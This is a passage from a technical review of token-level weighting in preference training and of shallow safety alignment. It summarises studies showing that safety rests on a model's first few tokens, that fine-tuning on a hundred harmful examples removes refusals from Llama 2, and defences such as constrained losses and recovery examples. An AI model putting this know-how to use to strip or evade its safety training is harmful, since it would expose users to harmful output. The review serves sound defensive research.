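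Qi and colleagues give more direct evidence that the opening matters. They had a DPO-trained model write the first tokens of an answer and its reference model write the rest. For the same total KL divergence from the reference model, these answers received a higher reward than answers from a blend of the two models at every token. But using the DPO model wherever the two models disagreed strongly, at any position, also outperformed the blend. The advantage may therefore come from using the DPO model where it differs most from the reference model, which is often but not always at the start.

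They don't recommend truncation as a way to improve alignment. They think it improves scores on metrics but may move a model further from what people value, because training then ignores most of the response.

### When the end decides

For tasks where the end of a response decides which one is better, cutting responses to equal length can remove the tokens that determined the label. Suppose a correct solution has 310 tokens, a wrong one has 300, and each states its answer in the last line. POET removes the last ten tokens of the correct solution, including its answer. The rejected solution keeps its wrong answer, so the pair still provides some signal. If the wrong solution is longer, POET cuts off its wrong answer, and training then lowers the probability of steps that may contain no mistake.

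The other corrections for length are gentler on this pair. SamPO keeps each token of the longer solution with a probability of 97%, and LD-DPO with α = 0.5 halves the weight of the last ten tokens. By comparison, an exponential decay with γ = 0.98 gives the final answer in both solutions a weight of about 0.002.

In a human evaluation by Lu and colleagues, annotators judged 83.6% of a 72-billion-parameter model's answers to logic and mathematics questions acceptable after training with SamPO, compared with 73.3% after DPO. POET has no comparable test. Adding it to DPO lowered Llama 3 8B Base's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 53.6% to 51.1%, but adding it to SimPO raised accuracy from 49.0% to 54.2%. Like the mathematics scores for temporal decay, these GSM8K scores measure only side effects of training on general instructions.

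## Safety training and the first words of a refusal

Refusals seem to be the best case for early weighting, because a model's first few words usually determine whether it complies, and POET's largest gains were in safety. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), a different group from the one that wrote *Shallow Preference Signals*, see this dependence on the first few words as a weakness. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, they argue that safety training changes a model's distribution mainly over the first few tokens and leaves the rest almost unchanged, which they call shallow safety alignment. Lin and colleagues had already found that divergence peaks early on ordinary prompts, but Qi, Panda and colleagues gave the first full account of what this means for safety.

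### A refusal phrase makes a base model look safe

Qi and colleagues tested models on HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories. GPT-4 Turbo scored each response from 1 to 5 for harm, and the harmfulness rate is the share of responses that scored 5. The chat version of Llama 2 7B began 96.1% of its responses with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and the instruct version of Gemma 7B began 96.7% with "I am unable".

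They then supplied the first words of a refusal and let each model continue. The table gives the harmfulness rate in per cent.

| Model | No phrase supplied | "I apologize" | "I am unable" | "I apologize, but I cannot" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, base | 68.6 | 14.4 | 8.1 | 2.1 |
| Llama 2 7B, chat | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma 7B, base | 85.4 | 14.1 | 3.9 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 7B, instruct | 2.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

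The base models have had no safety training, yet a short refusal phrase closes almost the whole gap. In ordinary text, people who refuse to do something rarely go on to do it, so the base model has already learned from pretraining how to continue a refusal. Safety training therefore only needs to make a few phrases more probable for a model to score well on a benchmark like this one.

The whole refusal phrase matters, not just its first word. A response that begins with "I apologize" still has a harmfulness rate of 14%, and adding "but I cannot" lowers it to 1–2%. The word "cannot" comes around the sixth token. An exponential decay with γ = 0.98 reduces the weight there only slightly, but a power law of $1/t$ cuts it to a sixth.

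### Divergence on harmful text

To look for evidence that training took this shortcut, Qi and colleagues measured the per-position KL divergence between the base and aligned versions of Llama and Gemma. They used the 330 HEx-PHI instructions, each paired with a harmful answer from a copy of GPT-3.5 Turbo that no longer refused. For both models, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later in the answer.

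This curve has a different meaning from the curves on ordinary prompts because it is measured on different text. On a chat model's own refusal, a low divergence at a late position means that the base model can also continue a refusal. On a harmful answer, it means that the chat model continues the harmful text much as the base model would, where the two should differ most. Suppose the base model gives the next harmful word a probability of 0.9 and a word that breaks off the answer 0.001. If the chat model gave these words 0.05 and 0.95, the divergence at that position would be about 6.4. Low values late in the answer therefore indicate that the chat model rarely breaks off.

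Late tokens are easier to predict, which lowers the divergence on any text. That doesn't excuse the low divergence here, because an aligned model that is certain of the next harmful word is unsafe whatever the reason for its certainty. The chat models had also learned to follow instructions and hold a conversation, so part of the early peak in divergence may have nothing to do with safety. Qi and colleagues infer that most of the total divergence falls on the first few tokens, but they plot averages by position and don't give the sum, and many small late divergences can make up most of a sum.

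Models with shallow alignment are fragile, because harmful text can follow whenever a response opens with something other than a refusal.

### Explanations from the training text and the objective

Qi and colleagues attribute the problem to the text that models learn from. In supervised fine-tuning, people write the example responses, and they don't naturally write ones that start to help with a crime and then refuse. In RLHF, the model learns from its own responses, so once it nearly always opens with a refusal, training has few chances to penalise what follows a harmful opening.

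The way response probabilities are calculated allows the same shortcut. A response's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so one tiny factor makes the whole product tiny. In DPO with β = 0.1, a difference of 20 between the two log-ratio sums corresponds to an 88% preference. If training lowers the probability of a harmful response's first token from 0.5 to one in a billion, that token alone produces the difference of 20, even if the probabilities of all later tokens stay the same. The factor that scales the update falls from 0.5 at a difference of zero to 0.018 at a difference of 40, so the pair then contributes little to training at any position.

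Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, derives shallowness from the objective itself. Each complete response $y$ has a harm score between 0 and 1, and training minimises

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[\text{Harm}(y)] + \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}),$$

where λ sets how strongly harm counts. Let $h(y_{\le t})$ be the expected harm of the finished response, given its tokens up to position $t$. As the model writes, this expectation moves up or down with each token until it equals the actual harm. The harm of a response is therefore the average harm plus the sum of these movements.

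To find the gradient, Young multiplies that sum by the gradient of the response's log-probability, which is also a sum over tokens. Most of the products average to zero. When the model chooses the token at position $t$, the earlier movements in expected harm have already happened and are constants. The later movements average to zero whichever token it chooses. Only the movement at position $t$ itself remains:

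$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[\text{Harm}] = \sum_t \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}}\Big[\mathrm{Cov}_{y_t}\big(h(y_{\le t}),\;\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid y_{<t})\big)\Big].$$

If every possible next token leads to the same expected harm, the covariance is zero and the harm term gives no signal at that position. When the first $k$ tokens determine the harm of a response, the gradient is exactly zero at all positions after $k$. Young calls the smallest such $k$ the harm horizon.

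For less clear-cut cases, the paper defines the harm information of a position as the average squared change in expected harm at that position. Suppose a model opens with "I" or "Sure", each half the time, and the expected harm is 0.1 after "I" and 0.9 after "Sure". Expected harm is 0.5 before the first token, so either opening changes it by 0.4, and the first position's harm information is 0.16. If every finished response has a harm of either 0 or 1, the total over all positions is 0.25, so the first position accounts for 64% of it. Young proves that the gradient at a position is at most proportional to the square root of its harm information. For small λ, if each position had its own parameters, the KL divergence at each position at the optimum would be at most of order λ² times its harm information.

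The paper concludes that standard objectives can't produce deep alignment, however well the optimisation works. This conclusion depends on the harm horizon. If a response that opens badly and then breaks off counts as less harmful than one that continues, the first tokens don't fix the harm, and the optimum of the same objective does include recovery. That optimum multiplies the base model's probability of each response by $e^{-\lambda\,\text{Harm}}$ and rescales. Suppose that after a harmful opening the base model breaks off 1% of the time, that breaking off brings the harm from 1 to 0, and that λ is 5. The optimal model then breaks off with a probability of

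$$\frac{0.01}{0.01 + 0.99\,e^{-5}} \approx 0.60.$$

Training may never reach the tokens that follow a harmful opening, because the gradient there is proportional to the probability of that opening. If the model opens this way once in a million responses, a training run of ordinary length will hardly ever sample one. On this explanation, which is also Qi and colleagues', shallow alignment results from limited sampling, and different training text can correct it.

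### Explanations from predictable tokens

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, assume that text becomes predictable once its direction is clear. More precisely, they assume that for any small $\epsilon$, there is a position $t_c$ after which the base model gives each next token of a training response a probability above $1-\epsilon$. They call this property autoregressive consistency and assume it holds for both refusals and harmful answers. Placing $t_c$ at the end of the response always satisfies the condition, so the assumption is informative only if $t_c$ is small.

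When one token has nearly all the probability, small changes to the network's raw scores barely change the distribution. Lyu and colleagues show that at positions after $t_c$

$$\big\|\nabla_\theta\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big\| < C\sqrt{2\epsilon},$$

where $C$ limits how strongly the raw scores respond to the network's parameters. They then apply the bound to the losses of supervised fine-tuning and DPO. At the start of training, the combined gradient from all late tokens is at most proportional to

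$$\frac{\sqrt{2\epsilon}}{1-\epsilon}\,(T-t_c),$$

where $T$ is the maximum response length. A theorem extends this over many steps of gradient descent: late tokens stay predictable, so their gradients stay small and their distributions stay close to the base model's. The theorem also requires a learning rate low enough to limit the total change to the network, which accounts for part of the result.

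To test the assumption, Lyu and colleagues measured the probability that the base versions of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B assigned to each next token in 256 refusals and 256 harmful answers. The average probability rose sharply after the first positions, then levelled off at around 0.5. They regard this as support for a "soft" version of their assumption, since open-ended text has many equally good continuations.

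A probability of 0.5 is too low to support the argument, though. With ε = 0.5, the fraction in the second bound is 2, so the bound no longer forces late gradients to be small. The gradient on a token's raw score, one minus its probability, averages 0.5 at these late positions. This is half the largest possible value, and a long response has hundreds of late tokens. The measurement shows that a typical early token has a larger gradient than a typical late one, but not that the early gradients add up to more than the late ones.

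*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) also claims that gradients concentrate on early tokens in supervised fine-tuning, RLHF and DPO, and gives two reasons. The first is that early tokens have shorter chains of dependency in the loss. This is doubtful for a transformer, the usual architecture of language models, because training processes all positions in parallel and every prediction passes through the same number of layers. The second is that early tokens influence all later predictions, so parameters that affect them receive gradients from many terms in the loss. The model's internal representations of early tokens do receive gradients from many terms, but all positions share the same parameters, so it doesn't follow that training changes mainly the early predictions.

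### A constraint on the first five tokens

Qi and colleagues measured gradients by token position while removing safety behaviour from the chat version of Llama 2. They fine-tuned the model on 100 harmful instructions paired with harmful answers. The first few tokens had much larger losses and gradients than the rest, because the chat model assigned a very low probability to a compliant opening. The model's output distribution also changed most at those positions. Six gradient steps raised the harmfulness rate from 1.5% to 87.9%.

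If the damage happens mainly in the opening, holding the opening still should prevent most of it. They designed a fine-tuning loss for this purpose, in which the strength of the constraint depends on token position. It uses example responses, not preference pairs:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\sum_t \frac{2}{\beta_t}\,\log\sigma(\beta_t\,\rho_t), \qquad \rho_t = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}.$$

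The reference model here is the aligned model before fine-tuning, and $\beta_t$ is a constant for each position.

For a very small $\beta_t$, the logarithm is almost a straight line, and the term for one token becomes

$$-\frac{2}{\beta_t}\log\sigma(\beta_t\rho_t) \approx \frac{2\log 2}{\beta_t} - \rho_t.$$

The first part and the aligned model's log-probability inside $\rho_t$ are constants, so minimising the rest is the same as ordinary fine-tuning. For a very large $\beta_t$, the term approaches $2\max(-\rho_t, 0)$, which is positive if the token has become less probable than under the aligned model and zero otherwise. Making the token more probable than under the aligned model therefore does not reduce the term further.

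Between these limits, the gradient is that of ordinary fine-tuning multiplied by an adaptive weight:

$$\omega_t = 2\,\sigma(-\beta_t\rho_t).$$

At the start of training, all log-ratios are zero, so the weight is 1 at every position. The weight at each position then falls as the token there becomes more probable, at a rate set by $\beta_t$. The table shows the weight for the three values of $\beta_t$ that Qi and colleagues chose.

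| Positions | $\beta_t$ | Weight at the start | Weight when the token is 2.7 times as probable | Weight when it is 148 times as probable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.76 | 0.15 |
| Tokens 2–5 | 2 | 1 | 0.24 | 0.0001 |
| Token 6 onwards | 0.1 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.76 |

In the weighted DPO loss, a large position weight speeds up training at a token and also stops it sooner. The factor $2/\beta_t$ in Qi and colleagues' loss separates these effects. Every token starts training at the speed of ordinary fine-tuning, and $\beta_t$ controls only how far the token can move before its gradient fades. Each token also has its own sigmoid, whereas in DPO all the tokens of a pair share one. Qi and colleagues also derive their loss from reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of strength $\beta_t$ at each position, much like the second reading of weighted DPO.

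The experiments compare the constrained loss with standard fine-tuning on harmful examples and on three harmless tasks, with results averaged over three runs. The harmless tasks are scored by ROUGE-1 (word overlap with a reference text) for dialogue summaries and database queries, and by accuracy for GSM8K.

| Fine-tuning data | Llama 2: harmfulness, standard → constrained (%) | Llama 2: task score | Gemma: harmfulness, standard → constrained (%) | Gemma: task score |
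|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples | 88.9 → 4.6 | – | 81.6 → 1.9 | – |
| Dialogue summaries | 23.4 → 3.2 | 51.7 → 50.1 | 2.0 → 2.4 | 51.5 → 51.9 |
| Database queries | 15.4 → 3.2 | 99.1 → 98.5 | 2.8 → 2.4 | 99.2 → 98.6 |
| GSM8K | 3.3 → 2.0 | 41.7 → 37.4 | 2.9 → 1.7 | 63.3 → 63.6 |

The constraint kept harmfulness low in every row. With two other kinds of harmful training data, it reduced harmfulness rates from 80–91% to 2–11%. Strongly constraining only five tokens had this effect, which supports the view that these models' safety depends mostly on the first few tokens of their responses.

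Qi and colleagues describe the task scores as comparable to those of standard fine-tuning. This is true for Gemma, but Llama 2 scores noticeably lower on GSM8K after constrained training. It solved 25.5% of the problems before fine-tuning. Standard training added 16.2 points and constrained training added 11.9, about a quarter less. The 4.3-point difference is roughly ten times the standard deviation between runs.

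The method protects a model only if whoever runs the training uses this loss. It suits models that customers fine-tune through a company's service, as Qi and colleagues suggest, but not models that anyone can download and train. It also preserves the model's existing alignment without deepening it.

### Fifty tokens at every position

In *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) constrain particular tokens instead of particular positions. They had the instruct version of Qwen2.5 7B respond to harmful questions and compared its next-token probabilities with those of the base model on the same text. For every token in the vocabulary, they averaged the difference in probability over all positions and responses. Their safety tokens are the 50 with the largest average increases, including "I", "cannot", "but", "provide" and the comma.

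To test whether the 50 safety tokens matter, Wang and colleagues changed the tokens' raw scores during generation. Adding 5 to the score of each safety token lowered the share of harmful responses from 33.5% to 0.5%, while the same change to random tokens left it at 35.0%. Blocking the safety tokens raised the share to 41.5%. Wang and colleagues conclude that safe behaviour depends strongly on these tokens. The drop to 0.5% fits that conclusion, but adding 5 multiplies a token's odds by about 148 at every step, which may also make the text too garbled to be harmful. The blocking result fits less well, because 58.5% of responses were still harmless without any of the safety tokens.

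During fine-tuning, PACT adds a KL penalty on the safety tokens at every position of the response. The penalty's target is the aligned model's distribution over these tokens, reweighted to favour tokens with larger increases. Because of this reweighting, even a model identical to the aligned one would usually have a nonzero penalty, so the loss also pushes probability towards the highest-weighted tokens.

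Wang and colleagues found that the aligned model's predictions are unreliable after harmful text, because its confidence in the safety tokens may fall. They therefore mix its usual predictions with those it makes when given the preceding response without the prompt. Their finding shows a limit of any constraint that keeps late positions close to a shallowly aligned model, since that model has little safety behaviour to preserve there.

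The PACT experiments covered four models with 1 to 9 billion parameters and three tasks, with up to 10% harmful examples in the training data. After training with PACT, the models gave harmful responses to 5.8–9.3% of requests on the StrongReject benchmark and a still substantial 13.5–29.5% on HarmBench. Their task accuracy was close to that of models trained with ordinary fine-tuning.

### What early weights leave out

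A standard safety benchmark scores a model's responses to plain harmful requests. A model that always opens with a refusal gets a perfect score, whatever it would write after a different opening. Giving early tokens more weight concentrates training on the tokens that decide this score, so it can raise the score without changing the model's predictions for later tokens. POET's safety gain was measured on plain requests of this kind, so it doesn't show how far past the opening tokens the change extends.

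Weighting early tokens more heavily may even remove some of the signal for deeper alignment. When a pair consists of a refusal and a harmful answer, the harmful answer is the rejected response. The loss terms for its later tokens lower the probability of continuing a harmful answer that has already begun, which is what deep alignment requires. The last 200 tokens of a 300-token harmful answer have 67% of its total weight with equal weights, but only 13% with γ = 0.98. If the refusal has 60 tokens and the harmful answer 400, POET cuts off 85% of the harmful text.

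Giving late tokens less weight may weaken training only a little, depending on how much their terms achieve in ordinary DPO. The opening tokens can build most of the margin by themselves, after which the pair hardly contributes to training. The late terms also only make one particular continuation less probable. They don't make a refusal more probable in its place, so the probability may shift to a harmful sentence with different wording.

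For a developer whose users send ordinary requests, a more reliable refusal at the start of a response is still an improvement. The problem arises when the developer treats a higher benchmark score as evidence that the whole response has become safer. To test whether it has, one could train models with and without extra weight on early tokens, using the same preference pairs, and plot their divergence from the reference model on harmful text.

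### Training that reaches later tokens

Qi and colleagues deepened alignment by changing the training text and left the token weights equal. Their safety recovery examples consist of a harmful instruction $x$, the first $k$ tokens of a harmful answer $h$, and a refusal $r$ that follows directly. The model learns to produce the refusal after the harmful opening:

$$\min_\theta\; 0.2\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log\pi_\theta(r\mid x,h_{\le k})\big] + 0.8\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log\pi_\theta(y'\mid x')\big].$$

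In half the cases $k$ is zero, which gives an ordinary refusal, and otherwise it is a random number from 1 to 100. When $k$ is above zero, the text switches abruptly from help to refusal, so human writers and the model would be unlikely to produce it without prompting. The second term uses harmless instructions $x'$ with the model's own earlier answers $y'$ to preserve its usual behaviour.

Further training with only 256 recovery examples made Llama 2's chat version diverge more from the base model well into the harmful answers. The model also gave harmful responses much less often in all of Qi and colleagues' robustness tests that involved no further fine-tuning, but it remained vulnerable to fine-tuning on harmful data. Its win rate on the original AlpacaEval, which compares answers with those of an older OpenAI model, fell from 51.8% to 49.5%, a difference that could be due to chance.

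Lyu and colleagues found that recovery examples made a model far more robust, while training the same model on ordinary refusals to the same kind of instructions left it fragile, so more safety data alone doesn't explain the improvement. They also found that recovery learned at the start of a response carries over only partly to later positions. Their own method therefore trains recovery throughout the response, choosing for each example a point from which the current model is least likely to return to a refusal. This made the model more robust at later positions than recovery examples did, and about as robust near the start.

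The success of recovery examples fits both explanations that rely on probabilities, and neither requires a larger weight on any position. After a harmful opening, the model gives the first word of a refusal a low probability, so that word has a large gradient however late it appears. Recovery examples also add harmful openings to the training text that the model would almost never sample by itself.

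The rise in late divergence would be weak evidence without the robustness tests. Young points out in an appendix that training on the opening also shifts later distributions, because all positions share the same parameters. That shift need not make the model more likely to break off a harmful answer. Evaluations should therefore also measure the probability of a return to refusal at several depths.

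Young proposes an objective that rewards this probability directly. It takes a set $R$ of recovery tokens, such as "Sorry", and a distribution $Q$ of harmful openings. To the usual objective it adds the penalty

$$\mu\,\mathbb{E}_{Q}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{t-1}\big(1-\pi_\theta(y_t\in R\mid y_{<t})\big)\Big],$$

where μ is its strength and γ a discount factor. Beyond the harm horizon, the best policy has a simple form. If the base model produces a recovery token with probability $p_0$ at position $t$, the optimal probability is

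$$\sigma\Big(\log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0} + \mu\gamma^{t-1}\Big).$$

With $p_0$ = 0.01, μ = 5 and γ = 1, the probability of recovery is 60% at every position. With γ = 0.98, it is 38% after ten tokens, 1.9% after 100 and 1.1% after 200. The decay that Shao and colleagues recommend for chat therefore leaves almost no chance of recovery deep in a response. Without decay, however, the total divergence from the base model grows with the length of the response. Young also notes that an abrupt refusal halfway through may sometimes be worse than finishing the response and adding context. The main text contains no experiments, so it is unclear whether a real network could learn this behaviour for the whole range of harmful openings.

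For models that reason at length, the opening is an even smaller part of the text. The reasoning can reveal harmful details although the final answer refuses. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, therefore train such models with GRPO and four rewards, which another language model scores:

- whether the reasoning assesses the safety of the request
- whether both the reasoning and the answer are free of harmful content
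- whether the two agree
- whether the answer offers useful advice along with a refusal

A refusal phrase at the start can't earn all four rewards. In Young's terms, these rewards put harm information at later positions, because the text there still affects the score. But each reward scores a long stretch of text as a whole, so the method changes what training rewards, not how it weights individual tokens.

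Safety training often weakens a model's reasoning, and Sun and colleagues try to prevent this by adjusting the gradients. Let $g_s$ be the gradient of the safety objective and $g_r$ that of the reasoning objective. If the two conflict, meaning that their inner product is negative, they remove the conflicting part:

$$\tilde g_s = g_s - \frac{\min(0,\langle g_s,g_r\rangle)}{\|g_r\|^2}\,g_r.$$

For $g_s = (2,-1)$ and $g_r = (0,1)$, the result is $(2,0)$, which leaves reasoning unchanged to a first approximation. The guarantee covers one small step on the reasoning examples in the current batch. For models with 1.5 to 671 billion parameters, Sun and colleagues report better safety and fewer needless refusals than earlier methods, with no loss of general reasoning ability.

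## Weights set by content instead of position

Position weighting gives the fifth token of every response the same weight, whether it is "cannot", a digit or a comma. If early tokens deserve more weight because the model's predictions are less certain there, or because those tokens more often decide the label, position is only a proxy for uncertainty or relevance, and a rule that measures these directly should work at least as well. Several groups have built such rules, which compute each token's weight from its probability, the model's attention or gradients.

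### Two opposite uses of uncertainty

Yoon, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *ConfPO*, train only on tokens that the model finds unlikely. Let $p_t$ be the probability that the model in training gives to the token at position $t$, $\bar p$ the average of these probabilities over the response, and $n$ the number of tokens below that average. ConfPO replaces SimPO's weight of $1/|y|$ with

$$w_t = \begin{cases}1/n & \text{if } p_t < \bar p,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

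As in SimPO, there is no reference model, so the weights multiply log-probabilities instead of log-ratios.

Yoon and colleagues chose this rule after measuring each token's gradient during training and finding that a few were very large and most were tiny. Measuring every token's gradient takes a separate backward pass per token, which is far too much computation. Low probability correlated strongly with a large gradient, and looking up a token's probability takes no extra computation. They report that ConfPO beat methods with equal weights on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard for several models. It also reduced overoptimisation, where a model moves further from the reference model without giving better answers.

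A token with a large gradient changes the model strongly but may not matter much for the preference. For example, ConfPO penalises an unusual but correct name in a rejected response at full weight because the model gives it a low probability.

Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *PORT*, treat large gradients in the opposite way. They study datasets with wrong labels, where a token with a large gradient does the most damage because it pushes the model hard in the wrong direction. They derive an upper bound on the resulting error in the gradient and find the weights that minimise it:

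$$w^*_t \propto \exp\big(-\lambda\,\eta\,\|\nabla\delta_t\|\big).$$

Here η is the probability that the pair's label is wrong, $\delta_t$ is the difference between the log-ratios of the two tokens at position $t$, and λ sets the strength of the correction. Nobody knows η for a given pair, and the gradient norm is expensive, so PORT uses a substitute. For each token, let $F$ be the share of all tokens in the training batch that have a lower probability. The weight at position $t$ is then

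$$w_t = c\,\exp\big(-a\,(F_{l,t} - F_{w,t})\big),$$

with $c = 1.5$ and $a = 0.3$ in the experiments. (One caption in the paper prints the exponent with the opposite sign.) If the model finds the rejected token much more natural than the preferred one, PORT takes this as a sign of a wrong label and lowers the weight of both tokens.

Two cases of a six-token response show how the two rules relate to position. In the first, the token probabilities rise steadily, so uncertainty falls. In the second, the fifth token is surprising, as a digit in a calculation might be. In both cases, the rejected response has the probabilities of the first case, and the batch contains only this pair.

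| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decay with γ = 0.98, both cases | 1 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| First case: probability | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| First case: ConfPO weight | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First case: PORT weight | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Second case: probability | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.95 |
| Second case: ConfPO weight | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
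| Second case: PORT weight | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.26 | 1.5 |

In the first case, ConfPO puts all its weight on the first half of the response, which emphasises early tokens much more than the decay does over so few tokens. Equal weights would already give these three tokens 84% of the gradient on the model's raw scores, so ConfPO exaggerates an existing emphasis. PORT does not emphasise early tokens, because uncertainty falls in both responses and the ranks cancel.

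ConfPO and PORT both use the model's own probabilities, but they differ further on the surprising fifth token, the only one where the content changed. ConfPO now trains on this token and drops the third. PORT lowers the fifth token's weight because the rejected response has a more predictable token in the same position.

In longer responses, ConfPO's early emphasis also looks less like a decay. Suppose the first ten tokens of a 300-token response each have a probability of 0.3. Of the other 290, 29 have a probability of 0.27 and are spread evenly, and the rest have 0.97. Average probability is then 0.3 over the opening and 0.9 afterwards, so a plot against position would show a steep fall in uncertainty. ConfPO selects 39 tokens, and most of them are not in the opening:

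| Weights | Share of the first 10 tokens | Share of the last 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 3% | 33% |
| Decay, γ = 0.98 | 18% | 1.5% |
| ConfPO | 26% | 26% |

ConfPO gives the opening even more weight than the decay does, but it also keeps the late tokens on which the model is unsure. In an example from Yoon and colleagues, the rejected answer sorts some numbers wrongly and ends with "1" instead of "99", and ConfPO selects that final "1". If uncertainty is the reason to emphasise early tokens, it is an equally good reason to emphasise late tokens like this one, which a decay down-weights.

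### How much PORT's weights can explain

PORT's weights vary little. The ranks lie between 0 and 1, so every weight is between 1.11 and 2.02, and no token counts more than about 1.8 times as much as another. Because all the weights are above 1, PORT also acts like DPO with a β about 50% larger. A larger β keeps the model closer to the reference model, which may itself help when some labels are wrong, because the model then memorises fewer of them. Running ordinary DPO with a 50% higher β would separate this effect from that of the token weights.

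The gains are large for such a narrow range of weights. Zhu and colleagues flipped 30% of the labels in AlpacaFarm, a dataset of instructions with pairs of answers, and trained two models on it. Llama 2 7B had a win rate of 56.8% after DPO and 67.6% after PORT, while Qwen3 4B had 46.3% after DPO and 53.6% after PORT. SamS, which selects pairs to train on and doesn't weight tokens, achieved much of the same gain, with win rates of 64.8% for Llama and 53.8% for Qwen3.

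On a safety dataset, as the share of flipped labels rose from 20% to 40%, the share of safe responses fell from 45% to 38% under DPO and from 56% to 53% under PORT.

The substitute for the gradient is a rough approximation. Its correlation with the quantity it replaces was 0.45 over 8,752 tokens, so it accounts for about a fifth of the variation. It also compares tokens that share only a position. Once two responses have diverged, the fortieth token of one does not correspond to the fortieth token of the other, and a difference in rank may only reflect that one is a name and the other a comma.

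PORT can treat a correct label as wrong when the model still ranks the pair wrongly. Zhu and colleagues' theory reflects this problem. For labels flipped at random, it guarantees an improvement only if the share of flipped labels exceeds the average of $\sigma(-\beta M)$, where $M$ is the margin on correctly labelled pairs. This average starts at 0.5, so with 30% of labels flipped, the guarantee applies only once training brings the average below 0.3. Until then, lower weights may remove more good signal than bad. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so PORT may still help earlier.

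### Signals of relevance to the preference

A token's uncertainty does not show which response the token favours. In *TIS-DPO*, Liu, Bai and colleagues (2025, a different group from the one behind LD-DPO) try to measure this directly. They argue that DPO would work best on an ideal dataset in which every token of a response has the same expected reward. Real data differ from this ideal, so they use importance sampling, which reweights samples from one distribution to represent another. Under their assumptions, the weight depends exponentially on the token's reward.

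They estimate the reward by comparing two models, $\pi_+$, which favours good responses, and $\pi_-$, which favours bad ones:

$$w_t = k\,\exp\Big(\mu\,\mathrm{clip}\Big(\log\frac{\pi_+(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_-(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})},\,L,\,U\Big)\Big).$$

The clip function keeps the estimate between $L$ and $U$. The constant μ is positive for preferred responses and negative for rejected ones. Suppose a token gives a correct intermediate result and has a probability of 0.6 under $\pi_+$ and 0.2 under $\pi_-$. If $k$ and the size of μ are both 1, the token has a weight of 3 in a preferred response and 1/3 in a rejected one, so training penalises it much less for appearing in a bad solution. The loss also corrects for the difference between the weighted KL divergences of the two responses.

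The two models can come from giving the original model two opposite prompts, from fine-tuning one copy on preferred responses and another on rejected ones, or from running DPO twice, once with the original labels and once with the labels swapped. Liu and colleagues found that running DPO twice worked best. They report large improvements over DPO and other baselines in harmlessness, helpfulness and summarisation, and they interpret plots of the weights as showing that the method finds the key tokens.

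The best version derives its weights from two models trained with DPO, so if ordinary DPO assigns credit to the wrong tokens, the weights will contain the same errors. The weights may also be most extreme for early tokens. DPO tends to change a model most near the start of a response, so two copies trained in opposite directions should differ most there. The sign of the difference would determine whether those weights are high or low.

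Huang and colleagues take the signal from attention, the mechanism by which a language model draws on earlier tokens when it predicts the next one. In their method, AttentionPO, the reference model reads both responses and names the better one with a single letter, without seeing the label. Let $a_t$ be the share of attention that this verdict pays to token $t$, averaged over the two orders of presentation. The weight is

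$$w_t = |y|\,a_t.$$

The shares sum to 1 within each response, so the total weight equals the response's length, as in DPO. The most heavily weighted tokens were mainly words of judgement such as "Yes", "True" and "No", and the beginnings of negations such as "doesn't". The table compares the method with DPO and SimPO on two versions of Llama 3 8B, with GPT-4o mini as the judge.

| Starting model | Method | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Raw win rate (%) | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard (%) |
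|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned base | DPO | 22.9 | 17.7 | 6.54 | 38.5 |
| Fine-tuned base | SimPO | 32.3 | 29.1 | 6.13 | 47.0 |
| Fine-tuned base | AttentionPO | 21.6 | 20.2 | 6.52 | 49.7 |
| Instruct | DPO | 49.0 | 44.7 | 6.73 | 54.0 |
| Instruct | SimPO | 56.8 | 47.7 | 6.51 | 54.9 |
| Instruct | AttentionPO | 60.8 | 58.3 | 7.19 | 52.1 |

On AlpacaEval 2, AttentionPO's gain is large for the instruct model, but it is well behind SimPO for the fine-tuned base model. AttentionPO leads on Arena-Hard for the base model, but its answers average 1,157 tokens, compared with 921 for DPO and 796 for SimPO. The comparison is also uneven because Huang and colleagues tuned β for their own method but took ready-made DPO and SimPO models from SimPO's developers.

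Swapping attention between models gives better evidence that the weights carry information. When the fine-tuned base model trained with attention from the instruct model, its Arena-Hard score rose from 49.7% to 58.2%. When the instruct model trained with attention from the weaker model, its score fell from 52.1% to 45.7%. The quality of the model supplying the attention therefore affects the result, which would be hard to explain if any uneven weights worked equally well.

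The weights can also come from a source other than attention. Huang and colleagues had the instruct model split each response into parts and rate the importance of each from 1 to 5. The model often failed to reproduce the text exactly, which left 10,111 usable training pairs out of about 60,000. Training for five passes on these pairs gave an Arena-Hard score of 61.4%, the best in their comparison of weight sources, though AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench scores were slightly lower than with attention.

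### Sparing the good parts of a rejected response

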